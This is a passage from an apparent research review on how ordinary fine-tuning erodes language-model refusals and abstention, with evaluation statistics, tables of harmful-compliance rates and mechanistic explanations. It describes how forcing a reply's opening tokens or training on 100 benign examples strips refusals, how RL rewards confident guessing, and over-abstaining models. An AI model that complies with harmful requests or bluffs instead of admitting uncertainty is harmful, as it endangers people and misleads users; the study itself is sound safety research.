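Sampling several replies to each prompt adds less information than the number of replies suggests. Five replies to each of 240 prompts produce 1,200 verdicts, but if the model always treats a given prompt the same way, these contain no more information than one reply per prompt. Treating them as independent would then make the margin of error less than half its proper size. Paraphrases of one request cause the same problem. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, notes that standard errors (the typical size of the random error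 in an estimate) can more than triple once they account for repeated sampling of the same item. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the usual remedy of resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when estimating the error.

Making many comparisons also produces false alarms. A team that checks five behaviours after each of five updates makes 25 comparisons. At the usual 5% significance level, about one of them will look significant even if nothing has changed. The worst value across the updates is especially likely to be a false alarm, because the team picks it for being extreme. Retesting that checkpoint on fresh prompts shows how much of the loss was due to chance.

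### Comparing replies prompt by prompt

Comparing a checkpoint with the reference model is much more sensitive when both get the same prompts. Most prompts will get the same verdict from both models, so the evidence of change is in the verdicts that flip. A flip towards compliance is a request that the reference model refused and the checkpoint fulfils, and a flip towards refusal is the reverse. If the update had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test gives the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed.

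In both of these invented cases, harmful compliance on 240 prompts rises from 14 replies (5.8%) to 24 (10%):

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Flips towards compliance | 12 | 22 |
| Flips towards refusal | 2 | 12 |
| Net change | +10 | +10 |
| Probability of so lopsided a result by chance | 1.3% | about 12% |

An unpaired test would put this probability at about 9% in both cases. With pairing, case A provides fairly strong evidence that the update weakened refusals. In case B, pairing shows that the model's replies have become less predictable, but the overall direction remains uncertain.

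Pairing also reduces the number of prompts needed. Telling 2% from 4% takes about 390 prompts if every flip is towards compliance, or about 780 if 3% of prompts flip towards compliance and 1% towards refusal. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for paired comparisons, with and without clusters of related questions, and recommends publishing the paired difference and its standard error. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado released every prompt, reply and verdict, so others can run paired tests on the results.

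The flips also matter individually. In case B, the checkpoint fulfils 22 requests that the reference model refused. If one of them asks for a nerve agent, a new refusal to write an insulting poem does not make up for fulfilling that request.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about knowledge in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*: remembering one president's name does not make up for forgetting another's. They compared almost 30 models with their earlier versions, question by question, and counted changes from right to wrong as forgetting and changes from wrong to right as backward transfer. Both counts can be large while average accuracy barely changes.

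Some flips happen by luck. On a multiple-choice test, a model may guess right before an update and wrong after it. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions that do this as:

((1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1)) × (1 − accuracy after)

Here k is the number of options. The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options, and that guesses before and after the update are independent. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, lucky guesses account for about 2 points of the apparent forgetting.

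Refusals have no fixed options, so this correction doesn't apply to them. But a model that samples its replies can still refuse a request on one run and fulfil it on the next. As with abstention labels, running the reference model twice shows how many flips are due to chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a similar check, which compares two samples from one model to see what result the method gives when nothing has changed.

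A statistically non-significant result doesn't show that an update was harmless. Suppose three of 240 prompts flip towards compliance and three towards refusal. The measured change is zero, but the 95% confidence interval extends about 2 points either way, so harmful compliance may have risen by as much as 2 points. To claim that a behaviour survived, the team needs to show that the whole interval stays within the largest loss the specification allows.

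### Random seeds and repeated runs

Fine-tuning is partly random because a random seed determines things such as the order of the training examples. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested 150 fine-tuned checkpoints on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. The most extreme case was a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained five times on the same data with the same settings. After four passes through the data, harmful compliance was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. Every version received the same requests, so the choice of prompts can't explain the gap.

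Part of the gap came from random sampling in the models' replies. Fraser and colleagues also tested individual models five times each and found that scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. When asked for a racist message, one fine-tuned model rebuked the user in one run and wrote xenophobic abuse in another.

Temperature is a sampling setting that makes replies more varied as it rises. The fine-tuned Llama models had higher average harmful compliance at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, but the Mistral models showed no clear difference. Fraser and colleagues recommend testing at every setting that users can choose.

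The number of seeds a team needs depends on the claim it wants to make. To decide whether a particular checkpoint is safe enough, it can test that checkpoint repeatedly, since no other version will reach users. To claim that one training method protects refusals better than another, it has to repeat the training with several seeds, because a single good result may be due to luck. In an update stream, this soon takes a lot of compute, since each seed requires repeating the whole sequence. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one task order with three seeds and found that final harmful compliance had a standard deviation of at most 2.5 points, much less than the difference between task orders.

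### Floors, ceilings and disagreeing tests

A refusal rate that starts near zero can't fall far. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, Llama-3-8B initially refused 4.8% of XSTest's harmless questions, so no update could lower that rate by more than 4.8 points. Unprotected training lowered it by 0.7 points. The same updates lowered the refusal rate on OR-Bench's hard prompts by 60 points. A team using only XSTest would have concluded that the model's willingness to refuse had hardly changed.

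The reverse happened when they trained the model on examples of refusals. Over-refusal rose by 20 points on XSTest, but by only 5 on the hard prompts, where the model already refused most requests. Tests with starting rates well away from 0% and 100% leave room for the rate to move in both directions. A team that has to use a test near either limit should publish the starting rate along with the change.

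Fine-tuning can also appear to improve safety on one test and worsen it on another. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) combined 1,840 harmful requests from four sources. After they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics, its rate of harmful replies was well below the original model's on SORRY-Bench but above it on prompts drawn from BeaverTails. Pooling such results would hide this difference, so the report should list each set of prompts separately.

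### When the judge is wrong

Most of these rates depend on another language model to judge the replies. Suppose the judge flags 90% of harmful replies and, by mistake, 3% of harmless ones. If the true rate is 4%, the measured rate is:

0.90 × 4% + 0.03 × 96% = about 6.5%

If the judge makes the same kinds of mistake before and after an update, the measured change is smaller than the true one but has the right sign. A true rise of 18 points would appear as a rise of nearly 16.

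The greater danger is that the update changes the style of the replies, which changes the judge's error rate. Suppose the true rate stays at 4%, but the judge now flags 10% of harmless replies. The measured rate doubles to 13%, and the team wrongly concludes that safety fell. Testing more prompts would only make the team more confident in that conclusion.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a real case of this when they trained Qwen3-4B on science questions with one-letter answers. The models often replied to harmful requests with a single letter too, and Llama Guard, a widely used safety judge, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. By its count, the rate of harmful replies rose from 27.0% in the original model to 48.7% in the most accurate checkpoint. To catch incoherent replies, Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend also measuring perplexity, which is how poorly another language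 model predicts a text.

Bach and colleagues used Llama Guard as well, and one of their updates taught multiple-choice medicine, so some of the harmful compliance they measured may be the judge's error. Such errors probably don't explain most of Llama's 41-point loss. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the one-letter science questions, its measured rate of harmful compliance rose only from 5.1% to 6.5%.

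A judge may also measure something other than what the team intends. SORRY-Bench's judge measures whether a reply fulfils the request, while Llama Guard measures whether the reply's content is unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that, for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, fulfilment mostly rose between the first and fifth passes through the training data while unsafe content fell. Both results could be correct, since a model can attempt a harmful task and produce something harmless.

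Answer-extraction scripts can fail in a similar way. Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained on code put their answers inside Python programs, where a scoring script could miss them. If the script does miss them, the change of format can look like forgotten knowledge.

Human checks are the best protection against these errors, and pairing leaves few enough replies to make them practical. SORRY-Bench's judge agreed with human annotators at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, a measure that discounts chance agreement. But that figure comes from the benchmark's original tests and may not hold for replies from a newly fine-tuned model. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not have people check their judges' verdicts. In case A above, only 14 of the 240 prompts flipped, so one person could read both models' replies to all 14 in an afternoon. It also helps to read a random sample of the other prompts'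 replies, because the judge can miss a flip by passing both replies when one should have failed.

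## What unprotected updates do to refusals

An unprotected update trains only on the new task, with no safety examples and no penalty for departing from the earlier model. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran sequences of three such updates as a baseline for their tests of replay and distillation. Harmful compliance rose in every sequence, and the size of the increase depended on the model and the order of the tasks.

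### Three updates in six orders

The tasks were code, German summaries and science questions. For each one, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter for three passes through 5,000 examples, then tested the checkpoint on their 240 HarmBench requests. The table shows the percentage that the model fulfilled after each update, compared with 52.1% for Mistral-7B and 5.8% for Llama-3-8B at the start:

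| Order of tasks | Mistral, 1st | 2nd | 3rd | Llama, 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 59.2 | 72.5 | 76.2 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 43.3 |
| Science, summaries, code | 65.4 | 72.9 | 57.9 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 19.6 |
| Summaries, code, science | 68.3 | 66.2 | 74.6 | 28.7 | 30.4 | 52.1 |
| Code, science, summaries | 59.2 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 30.4 | 34.6 | 33.8 |
| Summaries, science, code | 68.3 | 75.8 | 67.1 | 28.7 | 38.8 | 24.6 |
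| Science, code, summaries | 65.4 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 27.9 |
| Mean | 64.3 | 70.8 | 68.7 | 23.2 | 29.7 | 33.5 |

On average, the first update caused most of the damage, about 12 points of Mistral's 17-point rise and 17 points of Llama's 28-point rise.

One of the twelve results is too small to be conclusive on its own. After Mistral was fine-tuned on science, then summaries, then code, its harmful compliance rose by 5.8 points, or 14 more harmful replies out of 240. If the two tests had used separate samples of prompts, the 95% margin of error would be about 8.9 points. But both tests used the same prompts, so the rise could still be statistically significant in a paired test, provided no more than about 40 verdicts changed between the two. The other eleven rises are all larger than their unpaired margins.

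### Why the order matters

Llama fulfilled 19.6% of harmful requests after training on 15,000 examples in one order, and 52.1% after training on the same examples in another. Both models fulfilled the most harmful requests, on average, when training ended with science questions (75.4% for Mistral and 47.7% for Llama) and the fewest when it ended with code (62.5% and 22.1%). When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated the Mistral sequences with another random seed, the final tasks ranked the same way.

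After the science update, Llama's harmful compliance was 10.4% when science came first and averaged 47.7% when it came last. Much of this gap comes from the two updates that preceded science when it came last. The science update itself added 4.6 points when it came first and an average of 17.3 when it came last. On Mistral, the order had the opposite effect, and science added 13.3 points when it came first and about 6 when it came last. A team therefore can't rank its planned updates by trying each one on the original model, since science would have looked like the least harmful task for Llama.

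Harmful compliance also fell in some steps. Code training lowered it by 2.5 to 15 points in all four sequences where code came last, though never back to the starting level.

Code training does not always protect refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also split 5,000 code examples into three consecutive updates, and harmful compliance rose by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama. Repeated updates can therefore weaken refusals even when the tasks don't vary. These sequences used a third as much data as the mixed ones, so comparing them doesn't show whether variety makes the damage worse. Where harmful compliance fell after code training, one possible reason is that the models answered some harmful requests in a format that the judge did not count as harmful. Reading the published replies could test this.

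Bach and colleagues also found that harmful compliance varied widely with the order of training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on random subsets of four datasets, always starting with general instructions. Harmful compliance was 31.9% when mathematics came next, followed by medicine and reading comprehension, and 7.8% when mathematics and medicine were swapped. The 31.9% is an average over the four checkpoints, and the paper does not state whether the 7.8% is too, so the true difference may be smaller.

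In an earlier paper, *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) paired three safety tasks with three capability tasks and trained the Llama-2-7B base model on each pair in both orders. In all nine pairs, the model forgot more of the first task when that was the safety task, with an average loss of about 18 points, compared with about 4 when it was the capability task. In one pair, training on school science cut accuracy on a test of social bias from 98% to 55%, while the reverse order lowered the science score by only one point. The safety tasks were labelling toxic statements, answering questions that invite stereotypes and responding well to criticism. None tested refusals, so the results are evidence that safety training can be easy to overwrite, but they do not measure how quickly refusals fade.

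### Which updates these results describe

The size of the loss depends heavily on the model. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran the same six orders on Gemma-2-9B, harmful compliance rose from 2.1% to an average of 8.5%, ranging from 5.8% to 15.4%. Their experiments stop at three updates and 9 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the damage levels off or keeps growing with more updates.

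Many developers would not train a model without protecting its refusals. Olmo 3's developers, for example, included safety examples in both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The unprotected results apply better to an organisation that downloads an open-weight model and trains it repeatedly on its own data. For a developer that adds safety data to every round, they show what that data has to counteract.

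### A more permissive model or a less discerning one

Over the same updates, Llama also stopped refusing most of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts, which suggests that its threshold for refusing moved. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado do not calculate the discrimination measure d′ or the threshold c, but their average rates allow a rough estimate. The harmful prompts here are OR-Bench's toxic set, and each cell gives the value before and after three updates:

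| Model and harmless prompts | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, OR-Bench hard | 4.1% → 28.6% | 72.4% → 12.3% | 1.14 → 1.73 | −1.17 → 0.30 |
| Llama, XSTest | 4.1% → 28.6% | 4.8% → 4.1% | 3.40 → 2.30 | −0.04 → 0.59 |
| Mistral, OR-Bench hard | 43.1% → 75.8% | 13.0% → 4.0% | 1.30 → 1.05 | 0.48 → 1.23 |

The calculation counts a reply as a refusal if the judge did not mark it as harmful. Some of those replies may have been harmless attempts to comply, so the values are approximate.

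In every row c rose, meaning the model became more permissive. On OR-Bench, Llama's discrimination (d′) did not fall, and Mistral's fell only slightly. The larger fall on XSTest is less reliable because Llama initially refused only about 12 of the 250 harmless questions. If only the threshold had moved, Llama should have refused fewer than one afterward, so a few errors by the judge would be enough to make d′ appear to fall.

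Measurements of internal activations also suggest that fine-tuned models still represent whether a request is harmful. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used linear probes, which are weighted sums of a model's activations, to separate harmful from harmless requests. They fitted the probes on eight original models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to 138 versions that they had fine-tuned once on ordinary data.

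Probes read each model at two points: the last token of the user's request, and the last piece of formatting before the reply begins. At the end of the request, they separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. Just before the reply, the separation fell to a median of 38% of its original size in the 84 versions whose harmful compliance had risen by at least 10 points, compared with 87% in the others. The requests that a model went on to fulfil had moved furthest towards the harmless side.

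For example, Llama-3.1-8B initially refused to explain how to rob a bank, but after training on Alpaca, it gave a plan for one. At the end of the request, the probe still classified it as harmful, but just before the reply, the probe's score had fallen about halfway to the average for harmless requests. After training on school mathematics, the model still refused and the score barely changed.

This evidence is correlational, since a probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it. Cao and colleagues also drew their harmful and harmless requests from different datasets, which made the two kinds easier to tell apart. On requests from other sources, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation between the two kinds at the end of the request, so they may have lost some ability to distinguish them.

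### The first words of a reply

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why ordinary training weakens refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) groups them into those about the model and those about the training data. The best-supported explanation, which is about the model, is that safety training mainly changes how replies begin.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compares chat models with their base models. The two gave very different probabilities to the first few tokens of harmful replies, but much more similar ones to later tokens. The paper attributes this to how developers write safety examples. These examples rarely start to explain a crime and then stop, so a model gets little practice at refusing once it has begun to comply.

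Qi and colleagues tested the causal effect of a reply's opening words by changing them directly in two experiments. The Llama-2-7B base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of harmful requests. When they made its replies begin with a phrase such as "I cannot", the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. When they made chat models begin with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the rate rose from near zero to over 50%. An update that changes only the first few words can therefore change the whole reply.

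The evidence that fine-tuning weakens refusals by changing the first few tokens of a response is less direct. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and found that the probabilities of those tokens changed most. Harmful compliance rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. But the training data was deliberately harmful, and the link between the token changes and the loss of refusals was only a correlation. They also report that refusals lasted better when they limited how much the probabilities of the first few tokens could change during fine-tuning, which is stronger evidence that the opening words matter.

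In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with harmless data. Training all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 Alpaca examples raised harmful compliance from 6.2% to 75.4%. They also trained a version on about 10,000 extra refusals. The same update raised its harmful compliance from zero to 59.6%, but starting each reply with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered it to 2.1%. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognised the harmful requests. The result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a refusal phrase also reduces harmful compliance in base models that have never had safety training. The probes of Cao and colleagues are better evidence that recognition survives.

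In another experiment, Guo and colleagues copied activations from the model before the update into the updated model, at the point where it chooses its first word. They measured how much of the original preference for refusal words over compliant ones this restored. Copying the final layer's activations restored 96.9%. This is a causal test, but its outcome was almost certain because those activations directly determine the first word's probabilities. Copying earlier layers restored less, which suggests that the later layers contributed to the change.

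Training on the same 100 examples also lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 68.6% to 55.0%. This training was unusually damaging, so its results may not carry over to gentler updates.

Safety training affects how shallow refusals are. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary preference training with a version that introduced examples in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of a harmful reply, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens almost three times as strongly. It also did better when an attacker supplied the opening words of the reply. Neither result shows that its refusals would survive further fine-tuning.

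### Reversion towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, introduced the idea that tuned models revert towards their pretrained behaviour and called it elasticity. Their argument treats a model as a way of compressing its training data, since text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. Adding a little new data makes the model fit its older datasets less well. They derive that the loss for each dataset is inversely proportional to its size:

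loss of fit to dataset i ∝ 1 / |Dᵢ|

Fine-tuning a safety-trained model has been compared to pulling on two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. If a model had 10,000 times as much pretraining data as safety data, its fit to the safety data would worsen 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data.

The derivation assumes the model learns all the datasets together, but an update stream trains on them one at a time. Because the combined data is the same in any order, the formula can't explain why the same three tasks left Llama at 19.6% in one order and 52.1% in another, or why harmful compliance sometimes fell.

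Ji and colleagues also predict that a more strongly aligned model will revert faster. Guo and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the original Llama reached 75.4% harmful compliance. A version with 256 extra refusals reached 85.7%, as predicted, but the version with about 10,000 reached only 59.6%.

Bach and colleagues offer some support for elasticity. They fine-tuned two models on the fifth of the Dolly dataset that produced the largest gradients, meaning the examples that push hardest on the weights. Compared with training on examples near the median, this left both models closer to their pretrained behaviour and further from their aligned behaviour, and increased harmful compliance. But Llama remained much closer to its aligned version (a divergence of 0.14) than to its pretrained one (0.51). The experiment shows that the choice of examples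 affects refusals, but it does not establish that moving towards pretraining weakened them.

### Sharp edges and steep curves

Another explanation is that an aligned model sits in a "safety basin", a region of possible weights within which it keeps refusing. Bach and colleagues take this idea from a 2024 paper by ShengYun Peng and colleagues. To map a basin, researchers move a model's weights further and further in a random direction and measure harmful compliance along the way. Peng and colleagues found that harmful compliance stayed flat for small changes and then rose abruptly, while general ability declined gradually.

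These experiments change the weights directly, so they show that a large enough random change can destroy refusals. But fine-tuning doesn't change weights at random, and its effects often look more gradual. When Llama was fine-tuned on a series of tasks, with science first and summaries last, its harmful compliance rose from 5.8% to 10.4%, then 22.1%, then 27.9%. In individual training runs that Cao and colleagues followed, which ended with weakened refusals, harmful compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points after an eighth of the training steps. The model may still switch suddenly from refusing an individual request to complying with it, even when the overall rate rises slowly. But these results give a team no reason to assume that refusals won't change as long as the weights stay within some distance of their original values.

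Ung and colleagues connect forgetting to curvature, or how steeply the error on the old task rises as the weights move away from their trained values. For a small change in weights, Δθ, they use the approximation:

rise in error on the old task ≈ ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ ½ ρ ‖Δθ‖²

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the error, and ρ is its largest eigenvalue, which measures the steepest curvature. The same change in weights can therefore raise the error more where ρ is larger. Two of the three safety tasks had sharper curvature than the capability tasks, and curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting. This correlation is only suggestive because it is based on six tasks.

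Guo and colleagues' findings are hard to reconcile with this account. Extra safety training made refusals about 100 times less sensitive to weight changes in most layers, by a related measure of sharpness, yet fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples still broke them. After that update, sharpness in one part of the final layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions. That rise may be a cause or a symptom of the lost refusals.

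### Short answers and other features of the data

Bach and colleagues suggest that short answers may do the most damage, because chat models normally write at length and a one-word target forces a large correction. The Dolly examples with the largest gradients had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for examples near the median. Llama's harmful compliance was 15.1% after training on the large-gradient examples and 4.9% after training on the near-median ones. The two sets also contained different kinds of task, so the experiment can't show that short answers were responsible.

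Other results count against that explanation. Training the same Llama model on Vishnubhotla and colleagues' one-letter science answers raised its harmful compliance by only 1.4 points. Cao and colleagues found that training on everyday instructions did far more damage than training on narrow tasks. Across seven models with three seeds each, LoRA training raised harmful compliance by at least 10 points in all 21 runs on Alpaca, 18 on Dolly and 15 on a set of coding instructions. Training on mathematics problems or medical exam questions mostly changed it by only a few points.

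Data of this kind may teach a model to start helping straight away, which would fit the changes that Cao and colleagues saw just before the reply. Testing this would require training sets that differ only in how their answers begin.

Removing the examples that most resemble harmful data doesn't prevent the damage either. Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how similar their gradients were to those of harmful training data, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 least similar. Harmful compliance still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples.

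The same data can also affect two models differently. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, training on mathematics problems raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B but barely changed it in the other models. A team that switches to a new base model therefore has to retest its old training data.

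## What capability training does to honesty, abstention and calibration

In Cao and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics had little effect on most models' refusals, but it can do much more damage to abstention. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on competition mathematics with reinforcement learning. The model replied "I don't know" to 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and to 8% afterwards. Some other kinds of training make a model abstain more.

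### Abstention at each stage of training

The broadest comparison of training stages uses AbstentionBench, the collection of unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on it and measured abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Saying "I don't know", asking for missing details and correcting a false premise all counted as abstention. The judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, matched human labels 88% of the time.

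Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on medical questions with all patient information removed. Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 Instruct averaged 66% recall with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion. When models abstained, they were usually right to do so.

Because the Tülu 3 developers released a checkpoint from every stage of post-training, Kirichenko and colleagues could see where abstention changed:

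| Stage | 8B accuracy | 8B recall | 70B accuracy | 70B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
| Preference training | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |

Preference training raised recall by 10 points in both models, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by one or two. Drops that small could come from the judge scoring replies differently because their style changed. The averages also don't show that supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced the smaller model's recall on questions with missing context, possibly because the training data contained few such questions.

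Preference training doesn't improve every kind of honesty, since it made Olmo 3 more sycophantic.

### Reasoning training

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from:

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 81% | 46% |
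| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B | 80% | 43% |

In the two reasoning models, accuracy rose by 3 and 5 points, while recall fell by 20 and 28. Recall also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets. Both models learned by imitating reasoning written by another model, so reinforcement learning is not the only kind of training that can reduce recall. The loss isn't inevitable, since OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had an accuracy of 80% and a recall of 66%, about the same recall as the ordinary models.

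Letting s1.1 reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512 made it more accurate but did not improve abstention, which got worse on one set of unanswerable word problems. The model often expressed doubt in its reasoning but gave a definite answer anyway, so these models may still represent what they don't know. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised abstention recall in both ordinary and reasoning models. A team that sees abstention fall after an update could therefore try such a prompt first, although Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that prompting fixes the underlying problem.

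Later studies mostly support these findings. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. Every reasoning model was worse at abstaining than at answering, even when told that information might be missing. In four of the six families, the ordinary version was better at abstaining than at answering. The difference can't be attributed entirely to lost abstention, because reasoning training also improves answers and some of the pairs aren't the same model before and after training. The reasoning models identified what was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning, then continued.

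Thakur and colleagues separated the effect of reasoning from the effect of training by switching reasoning on and off in the same model. They used their questions about recent additions to Minecraft and gave the models no documents. Reasoning significantly lowered correct abstention in 8 of 13 models, by 14 points on average, and raised it significantly in none. When reasoning stopped a model from abstaining, the model usually denied that the item in the question existed. The finding changes if such denials count as abstention, so it matters how the specification defines abstention. When the models had documents, the effect varied by model. Across all 27 models in the study, newer ones were no better at abstaining.

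*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found a similar pattern in robotics. It gave models images with instructions for a robot, some of which were impossible or ambiguous. Raising the reasoning level of OpenAI's GPT 5.4 made it abstain less. Across six models, the abstention rate was 41.3% when the object in the instruction was missing, but only 2.6% when the instruction could refer to more than one object.

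### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary scoring rewards guessing. Suppose a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A model that is 10% sure of an answer can expect 0.1 points from guessing and nothing from abstaining, so to maximize its score it should always guess.

A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs k points and the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is:

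p − k(1 − p)

This is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). The table shows the expected score at three levels of confidence:

| Penalty, k | Answering pays above | 10% sure | 60% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.60 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.00 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the confidence threshold in the question's instructions, so the model can adjust to it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", and one gave partial credit.

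The same scoring can mislead a team that is choosing between checkpoints. Suppose checkpoints A and B both correctly answer the same 70 of 100 questions. A abstains on the other 30, while B guesses and gets three right. B leads 73 to 70 on accuracy, but a penalty of one point per error lowers B's score to 46 and leaves A's at 70.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers builds this incentive into training. In one common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model answers the same question several times. Each reply then gets an advantage:

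A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the reply's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model answers a question ten times, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. It replies "I don't know" five times and guesses five times, and one guess is right. The mean reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the right guess gets an advantage of 3 and each of the other nine replies gets −0.33. The advantages sum to +1.67 for the guesses and −1.67 for the abstentions, so this step pushes the model towards guessing even though four of the five guesses were wrong. If every guess had been wrong, all the rewards would have been equal and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

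### The "hallucination tax"

The experiment by Shi and colleagues shows the effect of this incentive. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems, using a different reinforcement learning algorithm but the same kind of reward. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. All the problems had answers, so the training never rewarded that reply. Abstention on unanswerable questions fell substantially in all four models. After training, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B abstained on 1% or less of these questions in each of the three test sets.

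Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with versions that had no answer, for example because a key fact was missing. On these, the model earned a reward only for "I don't know". The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were:

| Test | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention, unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% |
| Abstention, unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
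| Accuracy, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 90% | 85% |
| Accuracy, harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 72% | 72% |
| Accuracy, 2023 competition problems | 57% | 50% |

The recovery is large, but the 99% may partly reflect excessive abstention. Every answerable test was in mathematics, so none measured whether the model also began declining factual questions it could have answered. In a manual check, about 13% of the rewritten training problems failed, and any that still had an answer would have trained the model to abstain when it shouldn't. The proportion of rewritten problems needed also depends on the model. The 1.5-billion-parameter model barely responded to 10% and needed 30%.

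Training a model to abstain can make it decline too often. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, a version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to abstain when its documents don't contain the answer. Its correct abstention rate was 89.3%, compared with 35.7% for the original, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. Trust-Align 3B and two similar models balanced abstaining and answering about as well as the best ordinary models.

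### Rewards that include confidence

Another approach is to reward the model for reporting its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence, q, with every answer. The reward, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets it out, is:

R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the second term is the Brier score for that answer. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward reaches its maximum of p² when q equals p. If an answer has a 10% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.01 when the model reports 10% confidence and −0.63 when it reports 90%.

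This removes the incentive to bluff, but it doesn't teach the model to abstain. "I don't know" with zero confidence scores zero, so a guess at 10% confidence still scores slightly higher on average. A developer who wants abstention has to add a rule, such as withholding every answer with a stated confidence below 50%.

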